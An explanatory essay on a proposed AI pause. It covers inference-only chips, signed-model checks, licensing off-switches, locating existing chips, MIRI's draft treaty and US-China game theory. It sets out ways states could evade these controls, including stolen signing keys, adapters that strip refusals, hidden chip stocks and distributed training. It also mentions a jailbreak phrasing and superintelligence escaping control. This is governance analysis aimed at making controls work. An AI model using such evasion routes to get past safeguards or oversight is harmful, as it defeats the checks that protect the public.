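The surest way to stop a chip from training is to make its weights permanent. Taalas, a startup that showed its first product in February 2026, sells this as a way to save time and power. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, and produces 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Other AI chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, but the HC1 has no separate high-bandwidth memory. The Next Platform (2026) reports that Taalas instead combines read-only memory with SRAM, a fast rewritable kind.

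Nobody can retrain the base weights of an HC1 after it leaves the factory. GDG on Campus SSN, a student developers' group, adds that the chip has no general-purpose logic and no circuit for decoding instructions, so it can't run a training program. Someone who stole an HC1 would have a device that runs Llama 3.1 8B.

Nexithon Technologies puts the HC1 at roughly 48 times the speed of Nvidia's chips, which implies about 350 tokens a second for Nvidia. That speed is plausible for a single conversation, but an Nvidia chip can handle many conversations at once and then produces far more tokens in total. The HC1's advantage would therefore be smaller in a busy data center.

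Frontier models are also much larger than 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips, which would draw about 25 kilowatts. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so it would need its own lithography masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. If a full set of masks cost $10 million, 125 sets would cost $1.25 billion. A designer can cut this cost sharply by confining the weights to a few layers, so that all the chips share the masks for the other layers.

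All of this looks achievable. Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on development when it launched. AMD agreed on August 6 to buy the company and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, subject to regulators' approval. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chip company Cambricon and other institutions, also proposes a chip with a language model's weights built into its physical structure, mainly to save energy. The US and China, the two countries that matter most to a pause, therefore both have engineers who know the technique.

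The main commercial objection to chips hardwired to run a single model is that leading models change every few months. A pause would remove much of that objection, because if nobody may build a better model for ten years, a data center loses little by buying chips that can run only today's best.

The HC1 does have one rewritable part that matters for a pause. It accepts LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behavior without changing the originals. Instead of changing all 256 million weights in a 16,000 by 16,000 block, an adapter might add two blocks of 16,000 by 16, which together have 512,000 weights, or 0.2 percent as many. Someone with a copy of the model and a few ordinary chips could train an adapter elsewhere and load it onto the HC1. The adapter could teach the model a specialty or stop it from refusing dangerous requests, but it probably couldn't turn a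 weak model into a strong one. A regulator could require chips that don't accept adapters, but that would make the model harder to correct.

### Chips that run only signed models

A more flexible chip would load its weights from memory but accept only models that an authority had approved. The authority would run the model file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string that changes completely if any weight changes. It would then sign that string with a secret key. The chip would contain the matching public key, hash any model being loaded, and stop if the signature didn't match the hash.

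Phones and game consoles have long used cryptographic signatures to block unapproved software, so the mathematics behind them is well established. But hobbyists have defeated the checks on many consoles, usually by exploiting mistakes in the surrounding hardware or software. A console maker can tolerate a few pirates, but a pause might fail if one government found such a mistake and kept it secret.

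The chip would also need a narrow set of instructions. If it ran any program its owner supplied, a training program could present a new model's weights as ordinary data, and checking the weights would be useless. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests developing a similar chip, an accelerator that performs only the operations a standard language model needs for inference and has no general-purpose commands. It is meant to stop thieves from copying a company's weights, so AI companies might have their own reasons to pay for part of the work. The agenda also cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance that could withstand the best-funded governments would take 18 months to four years to develop.

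Unlike permanent weights, this approach would let one chip design run every approved model. Owners could replace a model without replacing the hardware, and factories could make one chip in large numbers instead of 125 kinds. But the pause would then depend entirely on the check and the secret key. Anyone who obtained the key could approve their own model for every such chip in the world.

### Limits on memory and links

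Engineers could also let owners choose which model a chip runs but remove something that training needs, such as the ability to rewrite the weights many times. A large training run might change the weights 100,000 times, while a company that runs finished models loads new weights only when it switches models. Suppose the memory for weights wore out after 1,000 rewrites. An owner could load a new model every week for 19 years, but the training run would wear out the memory when it was one percent complete.

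Flash memory already wears out in this way, though it is much slower to read than the memory on AI chips. A chip also needs some memory it can rewrite without limit, because a model has to keep track of the conversation. A cheater could try to store the weights there. Making that memory small would make this harder, but would also limit the length of the documents the model could read or the number of people it could serve at once.

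Total memory is another possible limit. A sealed box with two terabytes could run a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, if the working memory for conversations were separate. If training took 16 bytes per weight, the same box could train a model with at most 125 billion weights. To train a larger one, the owner would have to join several boxes, and limiting the links between them would slow the training. If each box had one connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending two terabytes of gradients after a training step would take about 27 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, these transfers alone would take about five years. The same connection could easily carry the text of the model's answers, which is tiny by comparison.

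But developers are learning to train models with less communication, as startups that train across continents do. If the boxes shared results only once every 500 steps, the average wait per step would fall from 27 minutes to about three seconds. Link limits set for today's methods could become ineffective during a ten-year pause, and tightening them on boxes already in use would require replacing the connections. Link limits therefore make more sense as a backup to another design than on their own.

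### Licenses and off-switches on ordinary chips

Many earlier proposals would control who may use a chip but leave it able to train AI models. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested a security module that lets a chip work only while it has a current license key from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls a similar scheme offline licensing and suggests it for less trusted actors, or for a time when the risks of AI development warrant it.

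*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes an off-switch built into a chip's circuits. Thousands of small blocks spread over the chip would each check for a license, so disabling one would achieve little. Each block would generate a random number, the regulator would sign it, and the block would check the signature against a public key in the circuit. The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old license. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches one from any earlier license is about one in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licenses. One published design for the random number generator uses only 70 transistors.

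Other proposals would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines licensing with caps on the number of operations and locks that tie a chip to particular models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce rules that the parties to an agreement could later update. The parties might allow inference this year, add small medical models next year, and permit large training runs once the pause ended. An inference-only chip can never be updated to allow training, so lifting a hardwired pause would mean manufacturing training chips again. Krueger may see that as an advantage, because he wants a pause with no fixed end.

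The strongest reason to prefer inference-only chips is that they remain bad at training even if an attacker defeats their security. A government that gets past the license check on an H100 has a chip that trains well, while one that gets past the signature check on an inference-only chip is still limited by its few instructions, little spare memory and slow links. A chip with permanent weights has no such check to defeat. Hardware security can fail through flaws in a chip's control software, physical tampering, signals that leak from a working chip, stolen keys or a dishonest employee, and a state has years to look for weaknesses in chips it physically holds.

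Licensing isn't ready to use either. CNAS warned that existing technology needed hardening before anyone relied on it against a determined opponent. Two years later, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still found that most hardware did not yet support full governance through the chip.

Operators could instead use any chips and prove mathematically which model they had run, but for now this takes too much computation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient complete system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt, and proves it only for an approximation of the model. Reports signed by the chip require much less computation, but a reader has to trust the manufacturer's keys and control software.

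| Approach | What it blocks | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent weights | Changing the base model, or running another one | New chips for each new model | On sale for a small model |
| Signed models and few instructions | Unapproved models and training programs | One key controls everything; little flexibility | Signatures mature, resistance to states still in development |
| Weight memory that wears out | Long training runs | Slower or less convenient memory | Early idea for AI chips |
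| Little memory, slow links | Large training runs across many boxes | Shorter documents or fewer users | Parts exist, but training methods are adapting |
| Licenses and off-switches | Any use without permission | Leaves a full training chip if defeated | Some commercial use, needs hardening |
| Secure processor with updatable rules | Whatever the current rules prohibit | Complexity, and the same risk if defeated | In development |

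### Can inference-only chips advance the frontier?

Krueger's word "cannot" is nearly right about training on chips with permanent weights, but it is too strong as a claim about AI progress in general. A finished model can do much of the work of improving AI, and an AI laboratory can run it on the same chips that a bank would use. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) bases its entire model of AI development on this feedback between one model and the next.

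During a pause, the laboratory would have trouble using its ideas. A better training method has to be used to train a model before it produces a better one, and most methods need testing before anyone can tell whether they work. But tests can be small. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model with about 1.5 billion weights at 16 bytes each. Unless the pause also covered such cards, researchers could test thousands of ideas suggested by approved models and save the best for whoever first obtained enough training chips. A hardwired pause could therefore hold back new models while knowledge of how to build them kept growing.

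An approved model can also write training material for an unapproved one, and no circuit can detect whether the model's output will be used that way. At the HC1's speed, one chip would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so 1,000 chips could write about 10 trillion tokens in a week. Llama 3.1 8B is too weak for its text to advance anything, but the same number of tokens from a frontier model could be valuable if an automatic check discarded wrong answers.

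The choice of design matters most for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is inference. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains on the best one. For each token of length, the attempts take 16 × 2N, or 32N, operations and the training takes 6N, so inference makes up 84 percent of the work. A cheater who could do the inference on inference-only chips would need only about a sixth as many hidden training chips.

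However, reinforcement learning works best when each round of attempts comes from the latest version of the model, which nobody would have approved. Chips with permanent weights or a reliable signature check could generate attempts only from the original model, so progress would soon stall. If those chips accepted unapproved adapters, though, the cheater could load each round's changes and keep training. Chips limited only by small memory or slow links would run every new version. The group's phrase "approved models" therefore matters as much as "inference-only", because a chip that couldn't train but could run any model would still allow most of this route.

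Existing models can also achieve more without further training. According to ACM Queue, a model with more compute for inference can refine its answers, sample several solutions and use outside tools. Faster chips let it do more of this in the same time. At 48 times the speed, an agent could finish a day's worth of writing and reasoning in half an hour, apart from time spent waiting for other programs. By turning the whole AI chip industry to inference, the plan might well make existing models more powerful in practice. *Beyond Training* (2026), an assessment of ways to govern inference, argues that as inference becomes a better substitute for training, certifying individual outputs should be treated as more urgent than its current readiness suggests.

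Several researchers who favor strong limits on AI accept that some inference would need supervision. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restrictions on training and on inference as separate tools, and says that governance would have to focus on inference if dangerous systems already existed. In that case, *The Closing Window* would have monitors look for prohibited work, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only models known to be harmless. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute and limit how long agents may work on their own.

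This kind of supervision removes some of the simplicity that makes a hardwired pause attractive. Inspectors would need to know what people ask their models to do, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy that counting chips does not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that inference takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all chips. A ban on using models for AI research can therefore tolerate far fewer missing chips than a ban on training, because a frontier training run needs thousands.

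### Who approves a model, and who repairs it?

The easiest rule to administer would approve every model that existed when the pause began. An authority could record the hash of each one and refuse any model made later. But this rule would also approve models that companies had been holding back because they considered them too easy to misuse. Requiring each model to pass a safety test would be more selective, but Krueger thinks no existing test can show that a model is safe. If he is right, approval could mean little more than that nobody had yet found a reason to refuse.

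*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raised the idea of secure inference-specific chips before the working group did, but listed how to identify low-risk systems as an open question. A cautious authority could approve only weaker models, or models for narrow uses such as biology and medicine. This would reduce the risk that inference speeds up AI research, but people would lose some of the systems they use now, and the pause would start to resemble a ban.

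The authority would also need keys that no single country controlled. If the US alone could sign models, China would have to assume that the US might secretly sign a new American one. The chips could instead require signatures from both governments, but then either could block a model, including an urgent fix to one already in use.

Fixing a flawed model would be awkward under any version of the plan, because changing a model's behavior usually requires a little more training. Suppose users discover, two years into the pause, a phrasing that makes an approved model explain how to produce a nerve agent. A filter outside the model could block the known phrasings immediately, but a lasting repair would require a small training run. The authority would therefore have to keep some training chips under guard and check that each repair didn't make the model more capable in other ways.

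With signed models, the repaired version could reach every data center within hours. With permanent weights, the owner could load an adapter if the chip accepted one, or wait about three months for a factory to make new chips. A manufacturer that added the weights in the last few layers of the chip could shorten the delay by keeping partly finished wafers in stock. Until the new chips arrived, the service would have to run with the flaw or shut down.

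Withdrawing a model is even harder. Chips that accept a model's signature would keep accepting it, so an owner who didn't want the repair could keep running the old version offline. Stolen chips with permanent weights would keep running their model until the chips wore out. An expiring license would solve this for both designs, as long as thieves couldn't bypass the license check.

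## Could the chips that already exist be found and controlled?

Even if factories switched to making inference-only chips, the chips already in data centers could go on training models for years. Krueger writes that a country that wanted to continue in secret would have to hide many of these chips or make new ones. He thinks hiding them would be hard because, according to the working group's analysis, "more than 99.9 percent of existing chips could be located and governed."

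Taken literally, the figure is a share of chips, not of computing power or sites. Suppose a country has one data center with 100,000 H100s and 100 small clusters, each with 50 chips that are a third as fast. Inspectors who found only the data center would find 95 percent of the chips, 98 percent of the computing power and one percent of the sites. The figure is also a forecast of what governments could do if they tried.

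### How many chips are there?

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Most AI chips are in American data centers, but *The Closing Window* reports that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

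To find 99.9 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips, governments could miss at most 20,200. Smaller and unknown owners alone hold 166 times that many. It is also easier to learn who owns a chip than which building it is in. The facilities Epoch AI identified house only 15 percent of the world's chips, or about three million.

This doesn't refute Krueger, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, using permits, company documents, satellite images and other public sources. A government could order every owner to report their chips and punish those who didn't. If outsiders can name the owners of 78 percent of the chips, cooperating governments could plausibly find well over 90 percent.

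The last few percent of chips are much harder to find, partly because it is hard to keep an accurate count. To know that it had found 99.9 percent of the chips, a government would need to know the total to within 0.1 percent, and no outside estimate is that precise. Factory records could be, because so few companies make the processors and the memory that goes with them. But chips also break. If owners wrote off two percent of the stock in a year, that would be 404,000 chips, 20 times as many as governments could miss and still meet the 99.9 percent target. Owners could have hidden any of those chips unless somebody had watched them being destroyed.

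### How to trace a chip

The search would start with sales records. Suppose Nvidia's books show that a server maker bought 2,000 chips and sold the finished machines to a cloud company. Inspectors visit the company, compare serial numbers and find 1,200 of the chips. The company produces a resale contract for another 500, which leads to the next buyer, but has no record of the last 300. The inspectors don't know where those 300 are, but they know how fast the chips are and who had them last.

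Physical traces make large sites easier to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, or roughly ten with cooling and other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect facilities above that size, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. Someone could also hide chips in a building that already uses a lot of power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center.

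Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill. They list which methods would find clusters of different sizes, and how soon:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Among the most useful methods |
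|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, sting operations, payments to owners |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, black market monitoring, payments to owners |
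| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For all but the very largest sites, governments would register clusters of a given size at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run. The training times are short because they assume each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which requires low-precision arithmetic and efficient software. At the 40 percent of top speed used in earlier examples, every run would take two and a half times as long, giving inspectors more time.

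Governments could buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity for moving them to a monitored building, which would suit owners with nothing to hide. The last 0.1 percent, 20,200 H100s, would cost about $600 million at $30,000 each, which a government could easily afford. But hiding that many would be just as affordable for a government, and a state with a secret project wouldn't sell.

Location checks could make the next generation of chips easier to track. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometers away. *The Closing Window* recommends making these checks compulsory and permanent, so that a chip would stop working if it failed to prove its location.

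Existing chips would need new control software for this, and Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install it. Governments could bundle it with security updates that most owners want, but Scher and colleagues don't expect the protection in today's chips to withstand a determined state. Location checks on the chips in Krueger's figure would therefore catch careless owners more often than they would catch governments.

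### What could the missing 0.1 percent do?

Suppose one government controls all 20,200 missing chips, each is as fast as an H100, and it trains a model on them for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

20,200 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is seven times the Sanders-Casar limit and 70 times MIRI's. It is about 23 times the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, and nearly twice the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model the same year. Outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, about seven times the hidden run.

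So the hidden chips couldn't train a new model at the scale of the largest recent runs in 100 days. Better training methods could narrow the gap. The low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* is a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would achieve as much as one of about 2 × 10²⁶ with 2025 methods. The cheat could also start from a strong model whose weights anyone can download and spend the whole run improving it. MIRI's draft limits such further training to 10²³ operations for this reason, and the hidden chips could do 700 times that.

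All 20,200 chips in one building would draw about 20 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect. Split equally among three sites, they would draw under seven megawatts at each, which satellites might miss. One of those sites could perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, so the cheat could exceed the Sanders-Casar limit without connecting the sites.

Spreading the chips more thinly would hide them better but make training much harder. In groups of 16, the 20,200 chips would occupy more than 1,260 sites. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with up to 80 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would have to be spread over at least 13 sites, which would exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. Over ordinary internet connections, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for those results.

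Each site could instead hold a complete, smaller model and combine its changes with those from other sites every few hundred steps, as the startups that train across continents do. But this limits the size of the model, and a slow or broken site can delay the rest. More than a thousand sites would also involve landlords, electricity suppliers and repair technicians, any of whom might reveal the operation. The chips that governments fail to find would probably belong to many owners with no common purpose, such as university departments and resellers who had lost track of them.

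Who has the missing chips therefore matters more than how many are missing. If one capable state held 20,200 of them, that would be a serious violation, but the same number scattered at random around the world would hardly threaten a ban on training. Krueger's 99.9 percent figure would be true in both cases.

Even scattered chips are useful for running a model. A finished model with a trillion weights fits on 7 to 25 H100s, so the missing chips could run between 800 and 2,900 copies, and copies in different cities needn't communicate. *The Closing Window* treats this as a reason to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no one knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, finding 99.9 percent of the chips would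 not be enough to contain it.

### The chips that smugglers have moved

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but smugglers have routed them through other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and one million H100s had probably already reached China this way. Even the low estimate is about five times the 20,200 chips that governments could safely miss. If governments found every other chip in the world, they would still have to find about 80 percent of the smuggled ones under the low estimate and 98 percent under the high one.

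Smuggling makes sales records much less useful. The records end at the last honest buyer, and *The Closing Window* warns that financial investigators may not be able to see later transfers either. In the cloud company example, the 300 missing chips would be a lead, but following it abroad could require help from a government that had benefited from the smuggling.

The Chinese government may still be able to find chips that are hidden from Washington. A Chinese company that bought smuggled H100s probably runs them in an ordinary data center, where its government could find them through the same reporting and inspections that would work in the United States. If China joined a pause and wanted to comply, it might find most of the smuggled chips quickly. If it wanted to cheat, those chips would be the obvious ones to omit from its declaration, because no American sales record would show that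 China had them.

### A treaty that keeps the old chips

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to govern the existing chips. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system. Other countries would join, and those that resisted would face sanctions and visa bans.

The limits on training have three levels:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach this level.
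- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only methods from an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the best models of the time to account for improvements in training methods.

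A separate rule would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The rule would also apply to chips in different buildings if fast links joined them. Large data centers could stay in place under their current owners, but owners of smaller clusters would often have to move their chips and use them remotely. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. To deal with the bookkeeping problem, a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

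At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They would check that each facility was running approved models rather than training new ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues think hardware that could securely report its own activity is two to five years away. They would also restrict AI research so that better methods didn't make the limits obsolete.

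The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but the accompanying timetable allows two years for the smallest of them. The timetable is more believable. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become "quite difficult" below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at a different organization, also conclude that as sites get smaller, finding hidden ones is the first part of such an agreement to fail. They think governments could still track new chips and supervise declared ones, even with much lower limits.

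### Monitor the old chips or replace them?

Under MIRI's draft, the chips that inspectors have found could still train models, so a government could break the agreement openly and use them. Suppose China registered all 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, then expelled the inspectors. If it could link the chips and run them at 40 percent of their top speed, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six hours. In 100 days it could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷, about 55 times as many as a secret project with the missing 0.1 percent. The United States would pose a greater threat to China if it did the same, because its companies own many more chips.

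The hardwired pause is meant to remove this option. If inference-only chips trained at one percent of the speed, the same seizure would take about 26 days instead of six hours, giving other governments at least some time to respond.

Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic remedy, shutting down the existing chips and the factories that make them. They accept that this might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they rejected it because people would lose the economic benefits of running today's models. Inference-only chips would keep most of those benefits. In the meantime, the draft relies on deterrence. Gathering the chips into known buildings makes them easier to watch and, as a last resort, to attack. Before withdrawing, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chips, but one determined to train a dangerous model might refuse.

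Krueger's plan to replace existing chips has the same problem with missing chips as MIRI's, because inspectors must find an old chip before they can destroy it. If governments scrapped the old chips first, people might have to do without AI services for the one to four years that manufacturing inference-only chips could take. If governments waited for the new chips, they would have to monitor the old ones in the meantime. Krueger's plan would therefore probably begin with something like MIRI's draft and replace it gradually, one data center at a time. Its advantage is that the most intrusive monitoring could eventually end, whereas MIRI's halt might last for decades and require inspectors throughout.

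### Why the search gets harder

Most of this reasoning assumes that dangerous models need many thousands of chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concludes that states could probably detect every relevant data center as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. If training methods improved threefold each year, an equally capable model would need only about 11,000 chips after two years and 3,700 after three. A data center with 11,000 chips is already close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. *The Closing Window* gives a range that goes up to a sixtyfold improvement each year, which would reduce the number to about 1,700 after one year.

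MIRI's limit of 16 chips would need to fall just as fast. After two years of threefold progress a year, it would have to drop below two chips to give the same assurance, and inspectors would be looking for individual machines. *The Closing Window* describes an end point where someone can train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and controlling chips would no longer work.

The chips are also spreading. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile them, and some might refuse to open military data centers. *The Closing Window* stresses that the number of untracked chips matters more than the share. If the world's stock grew to 100 million and governments found 99.9 percent of it, they would miss 100,000 chips, enough for a large secret run. The danger could increase fivefold without any change in Krueger's percentage.

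*The Closing Window* also comes from MIRI, so it isn't independent support for the draft treaty, but its main argument doesn't depend on MIRI's view of superintelligence. It would be difficult for governments to recall chips, and nearly impossible for them to make researchers forget a better algorithm. They also might not notice when control had become impossible, because nobody knows how many hidden chips that would take. The paper therefore recommends cheap steps now, such as recording who owns chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying their own chips.

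A cheat's hidden chips could become more dangerous during a hardwired pause, even though no new training chips would be added to the stock, because training methods could keep improving. Suppose a fifth of the 20,200 hidden chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them. After three years, about 10,300 would be left. If training methods improved threefold each year, those chips would do the work of 279,000 chips using today's methods, making the hidden stock nearly 14 times as dangerous as it was at the start. It would become less dangerous only if methods improved by less than a factor of 1.25 a year. Keeping progress that slow would probably require limits on research as well as chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centers.

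## Could a pause work without trusting China?

If the United States stopped training more capable models and China did not, American companies would lose their lead and Chinese companies would build the next generation of models. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Krueger thinks, Americans would then face the same danger with less influence over it. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the first part of this argument in September 2026, when he said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

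Krueger replies that a pause can work "without trusting China". He claims that a US pause would be worth having alone, that countries could verify an international one, and that inference-only chips would make cheating hard even for a government nobody trusts. His only support for the first claim is a poll showing that the public favors a US pause, which isn't evidence that it would work.

### A game with two players

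Game theory can show why the objection is powerful and when it fails. In this example, each government chooses to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The table gives each outcome a score for the US and then for China. The scores are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| Choices | If AI is sure to stay under control | If there is a 20% chance that it escapes |
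|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| US pauses, China continues | 0, 4 | −2, 1.2 |
| US continues, China pauses | 4, 0 | 1.2, −2 |
| Both continue | 1, 1 | −1.2, −1.2 |

In the middle column, the US does better by continuing, whether or not China pauses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China continues. China faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios made the same comparison about AI companies in July.

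The right-hand column assumes that both countries would lose 10 points if a superintelligence escaped human control, whoever built it. Continuing alone is now worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, less than the 3 from a joint pause. A government that expects the other to pause will therefore prefer to pause too, but one that expects the other to continue will still prefer to continue, because −1.2 is better than −2. Both countries pausing and both continuing are each outcomes that can last, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

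How confident a government needs to be that the other will pause depends on *p*, the chance that superintelligence escapes. With these scores, pausing gains a government 14*p* − 1 points if the other also pauses, and loses it 1 − *p* points if the other doesn't. Pausing is the better bet when the probability that the other will pause is above (1 − *p*) / (13*p*). This threshold is 69 percent if *p* is 10 percent, 31 percent if *p* is 20 percent, and 8 percent if *p* is 50 percent. If *p* is below about 7 percent, pausing is the worse bet even if the other government is certain to pause.

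If both governments were certain that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, neither would expect to gain by building it, so neither would be tempted to cheat. But a country that believes this is still not protected from a rival that doesn't and might build it. The second half of the objection, that the danger remains, is therefore harder to answer than the first.

Verification helps by lowering the reward for cheating. The score of 4 applies only if the cheater keeps its head start. A country caught after two months would gain only two months before its rival resumed. Shlomit Wagman, former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, bases a proposal on this idea in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that keeping the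 agreement is the rational choice.

### What the two governments believe

President Trump appears to think the middle column is right. On September 13, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Trump claimed an American lead over China in AI and made clear he intended to preserve it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that he also compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" raising scenarios that won't happen. A president who puts the chance of losing control near zero has no reason to pause, even if he is sure that China would pause too. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder. He wanted AI companies held accountable for what they create, but he also thought it important to stay ahead.

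The same weekend, Xi Jinping used the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi to pitch a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. The network would spread AI, but it need not conflict with a halt to new training, since countries could go on sharing existing models. It would be harder to reconcile with chips that run only models on an approved list, especially if Washington had a veto over the list.

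China's official response to Amodei was hostile. The foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) offers a less discouraging explanation: most of the official criticism was about Amodei's treatment of China and barely touched on the idea of slowing down. Amodei had tied the slowdown to tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's. He had also written that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

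Outside the government, Zhuang found skepticism more often than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted the plan was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one response. An analysis from Fudan University shows both attitudes. It accurately describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as conditional on laboratories in several countries, including the US and China, stopping together, and then examines how the company built up its "AI safety narrative".

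The experts Chen quotes in the Global Times argued that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its risks, which is the reasoning of the right-hand column. That is weak evidence about what Beijing would sign, since the article was mainly meant to criticize Washington. But Americans may also be wrong about what China wants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the fear of losing the race began with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities. If Chinese leaders care less about reaching superintelligence first than Washington assumes, then China's score of 4 for continuing alone is too high, and a deal would be easier than the table suggests.

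The two governments had chances to discuss this. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and they planned a dialogue for September, with Bessent leading the American side, before Xi's visit to the US late that month. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to use the dialogue to start talking about the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty and mentioned a report denying that they would discuss AI at all. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement from the leaders' meeting. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also said not to count them out.

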